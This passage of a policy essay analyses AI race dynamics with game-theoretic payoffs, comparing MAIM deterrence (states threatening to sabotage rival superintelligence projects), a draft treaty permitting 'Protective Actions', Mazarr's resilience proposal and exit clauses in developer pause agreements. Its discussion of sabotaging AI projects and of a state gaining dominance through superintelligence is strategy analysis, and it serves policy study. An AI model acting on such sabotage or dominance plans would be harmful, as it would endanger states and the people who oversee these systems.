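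Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still persuade a country to hold back.

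Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, using less favourable payoffs. At one stage of their argument, a country gets 3 if both countries hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They mean only the order of these numbers to matter, but that order makes racing the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race.

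Their case then depends on another of their claims, that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival would have a 20% chance of holding back if the country raced. It would be worthwhile for the country to hold back if doing so raised that chance above 47%. Such an increase is plausible for two governments that watch each other closely, but nobody has measured it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. That argument is harder to defend now. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump announced in October 2026 a federal unit under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States in the lead.

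### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of preventive action could itself keep the peace. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, called this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all others, and that no promise of good behaviour would reassure its rivals. The rivals would therefore disable its project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none should openly bid for dominance.

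The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop an AI project before anyone has used it, rather than to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should agree on warning steps, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, and let one another verify what they are doing.

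Political scientists at the think tank RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state whose project is disabled loses roughly what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. Suppose holding back is worth 2 to a state and dominance is worth 5. If failure also leaves it with 2, it loses nothing by trying, however likely its rivals are to stop it. If failure leaves it with only 1, it should hold back once the chance of being stopped exceeds 75%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined state, because the state would have to spend resources on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

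#### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest threshold is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, but AI is taking over research gradually. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about an early-warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would know far less than either of them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects a thousand small steps, with some fields progressing far ahead of others, so that no single moment would justify an attack.

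Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But a new way of training AI models, unlike a national power cut, could go unnoticed for months.

#### Can states see enough?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. China's DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing than its American competitors. A state could also overestimate a threat, for example by treating chips bought for an ordinary cloud service as preparation for a bid for dominance.

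False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and that intelligence agencies would notice 80% of such cases but also raise an alarm in 10% of all other years. Only about 30% of their alarms would be real. Better spying would help, but it might also let one side steal the other's methods, and the spying itself could look hostile.

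#### Would it escalate?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other for ambiguous signs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better security could make milder forms of disruption ineffective. A state that wanted to keep its threat credible might then have only military options.

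Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that agreed warning steps would reduce them. They are right that states might attack each other even without a doctrine. But a government that has publicly promised to act may find it harder to wait for better evidence, since waiting would make its next threat less believable.

Even MAIM's supporters see it as a way to gain some years to reach a more stable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it could not last because, as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually need fewer large data centres, leaving rivals with fewer obvious targets. They think deterrence deserves further study as a temporary measure, but prefer cooperation.

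### Two alternatives for governments

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also rely on force as a last resort, but it first defines what members may not do. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. It would also restrict research, because without such limits better algorithms would cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Within two years, a permitted run could match one that had needed nine times as much computing.

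A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Article XII then allows any member to take "Protective Actions", from cyber operations to military force, if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in emergencies, the member taking action must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's executive council reviews the action.

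These rules would prevent some of the misunderstandings that are likely under MAIM, but a member could still act alone because the council reviews an action only after it has begun. Challenge inspections need the council's consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to trust it or use Article XII. Article XII also covers countries that never joined, and those countries have not promised to refrain from retaliation.

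Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He knows that neither would rely on a promise alone, so he also wants better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. To become more resilient, each country would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its computer security and prepare society for AI-related emergencies.

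Resilience lowers the value of acting now. In the two-period example, suppose better protection cut the declining side's chance of winning a contest today from 0.7 to 0.6 and left its later chance at 0.2. The value of acting would then fall from 1.23 to 1.04, below the 1.09 from waiting. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily protecting an AI project could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Protecting power grids and hospitals would be less provocative than protecting the data centre that trains the next model.

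| | MAIM | Draft treaty | Mazarr's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should discourage a bid for dominance | Rivals would disable the project | Inspections, sanctions and finally force | Rivals could withstand it and retaliate |
| Who decides when to act | Each state | Each member, with a later review | Nobody; both sides promise not to pre-empt |
| What happens to AI progress | The most threatening projects slow down | General-purpose AI stops advancing | It continues |
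| Main weakness | States may act on bad evidence | No major government supports it | A sudden leap could overwhelm the defences |

Mazarr's approach seems best if progress is gradual, and it needs the least cooperation. It does little to address the concern that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, because both countries would keep developing AI. A later government could also break the promise not to attack, a weakness that Patell and Guest identified in other promises of restraint.

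### Terms for newcomers

Companies cannot lawfully threaten to disable a competitor's project, so they need other ways to deal with outsiders, such as making it attractive to join. Cedar could close two-thirds of its nine-month gap by staying out of a six-month pause, and it would give up that entire gain if it had to stop on the day it joined.

Alder and Birch could wait until Cedar was three months behind them before asking it to stop. Cedar could join without giving anything up before then, but Alder and Birch would lose much of their lead. They could instead offer Cedar access to their models, but rewarding a rival for holding back is risky under competition law. The same law might stop them from jointly refusing to supply a company that stayed out.

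Entry terms have to be the same for everyone, or outsiders will suspect that the agreement exists to protect its founders. Small developers should not need to join until their models approach an agreed level of ability. Even with good terms, members can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so they would have to consider what outsiders could build from it.

### When an outsider nears the frontier

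An exit clause releases the members if an outsider gets too close. Amodei's condition that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China has a similar effect. Without such a limit, a cautious developer might refuse to pause at all for fear that an outsider would overtake it.

The agreement has to release its members early enough for them to respond. If they need a month to detect the outsider's progress, a month to confirm it and a month to restart, the clause should apply when the outsider is still three months behind. If the outsider is six months behind today and moves at its usual pace, the pause could last only three months. If it moved at half that pace because it had less to copy, the pause could last six months.

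The clause can also cause the agreement it is meant to protect to collapse early. Suppose everyone expects it to apply in month six. A member that secretly restarts in month five gains a month's lead and risks little, because the agreement is about to end anyway. The others can foresee this, so they have reason to restart in month four. Even honest members would prepare to restart quickly. If Birch could restart in two weeks and Alder needed two months, Birch would gain a lead of about six weeks once the clause applied, so Alder would want to be just as ready. A member that wanted to leave might also license its best model to the outsider to bring the date forward.

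Mistaken estimates could also end the agreement. Suppose an outsider stays six months behind, but monthly estimates of its distance typically miss by about two months in either direction. Each month's estimate then has a 7% chance of wrongly falling below three months. If errors are independent and one low estimate is enough to release the members, the agreement has a 56% chance of ending by mistake within a year. Requiring two low estimates in a row would cut this to less than 5%, but would delay the response to a real threat by a month.

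Naval treaties offer a precedent. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France limited their battleships to 35,000 tons, with a clause that let them build larger ones if an outsider did. Japan had refused to sign, and in 1938 it would not disclose what it was building, so the three members raised their limit to 45,000 tons. They were right to suspect Japan, which was secretly building battleships of more than 60,000 tons. Because the members raised the limit instead of abolishing it, they still had some protection against one another.

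AI developers could copy this by letting members resume only at the outsider's pace and all on the same date. An independent evaluator should decide whether the outsider has come close enough, because every member has a stake in the answer. Governments would face a similar decision under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues expect leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

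### Asking for government backing

Amodei's September 2026 proposal depends on governments for most of its reach. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, it starts by placing outside reviewers in the companies, then adds common standards within democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. It also includes strict limits on chip exports, which would slow an outsider down and let the members pause for longer. But export limits are also a way to hold back a rival, so they could make the Chinese government less willing to negotiate.

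David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, as quoted in The Straits Times. A company needs no permission to pause on its own, but it cannot make a competitor in its own country join, let alone one in China.

A national law could bind every American developer, including those that oppose a slowdown. This would help because the leading American companies' closest competitors are mostly one another. The law would not bind Chinese developers, so it would need its own exit clause or an agreement with China. It would also be hard to get the present administration to enforce a joint slowdown, because the unit Trump created in October is meant to keep America ahead.
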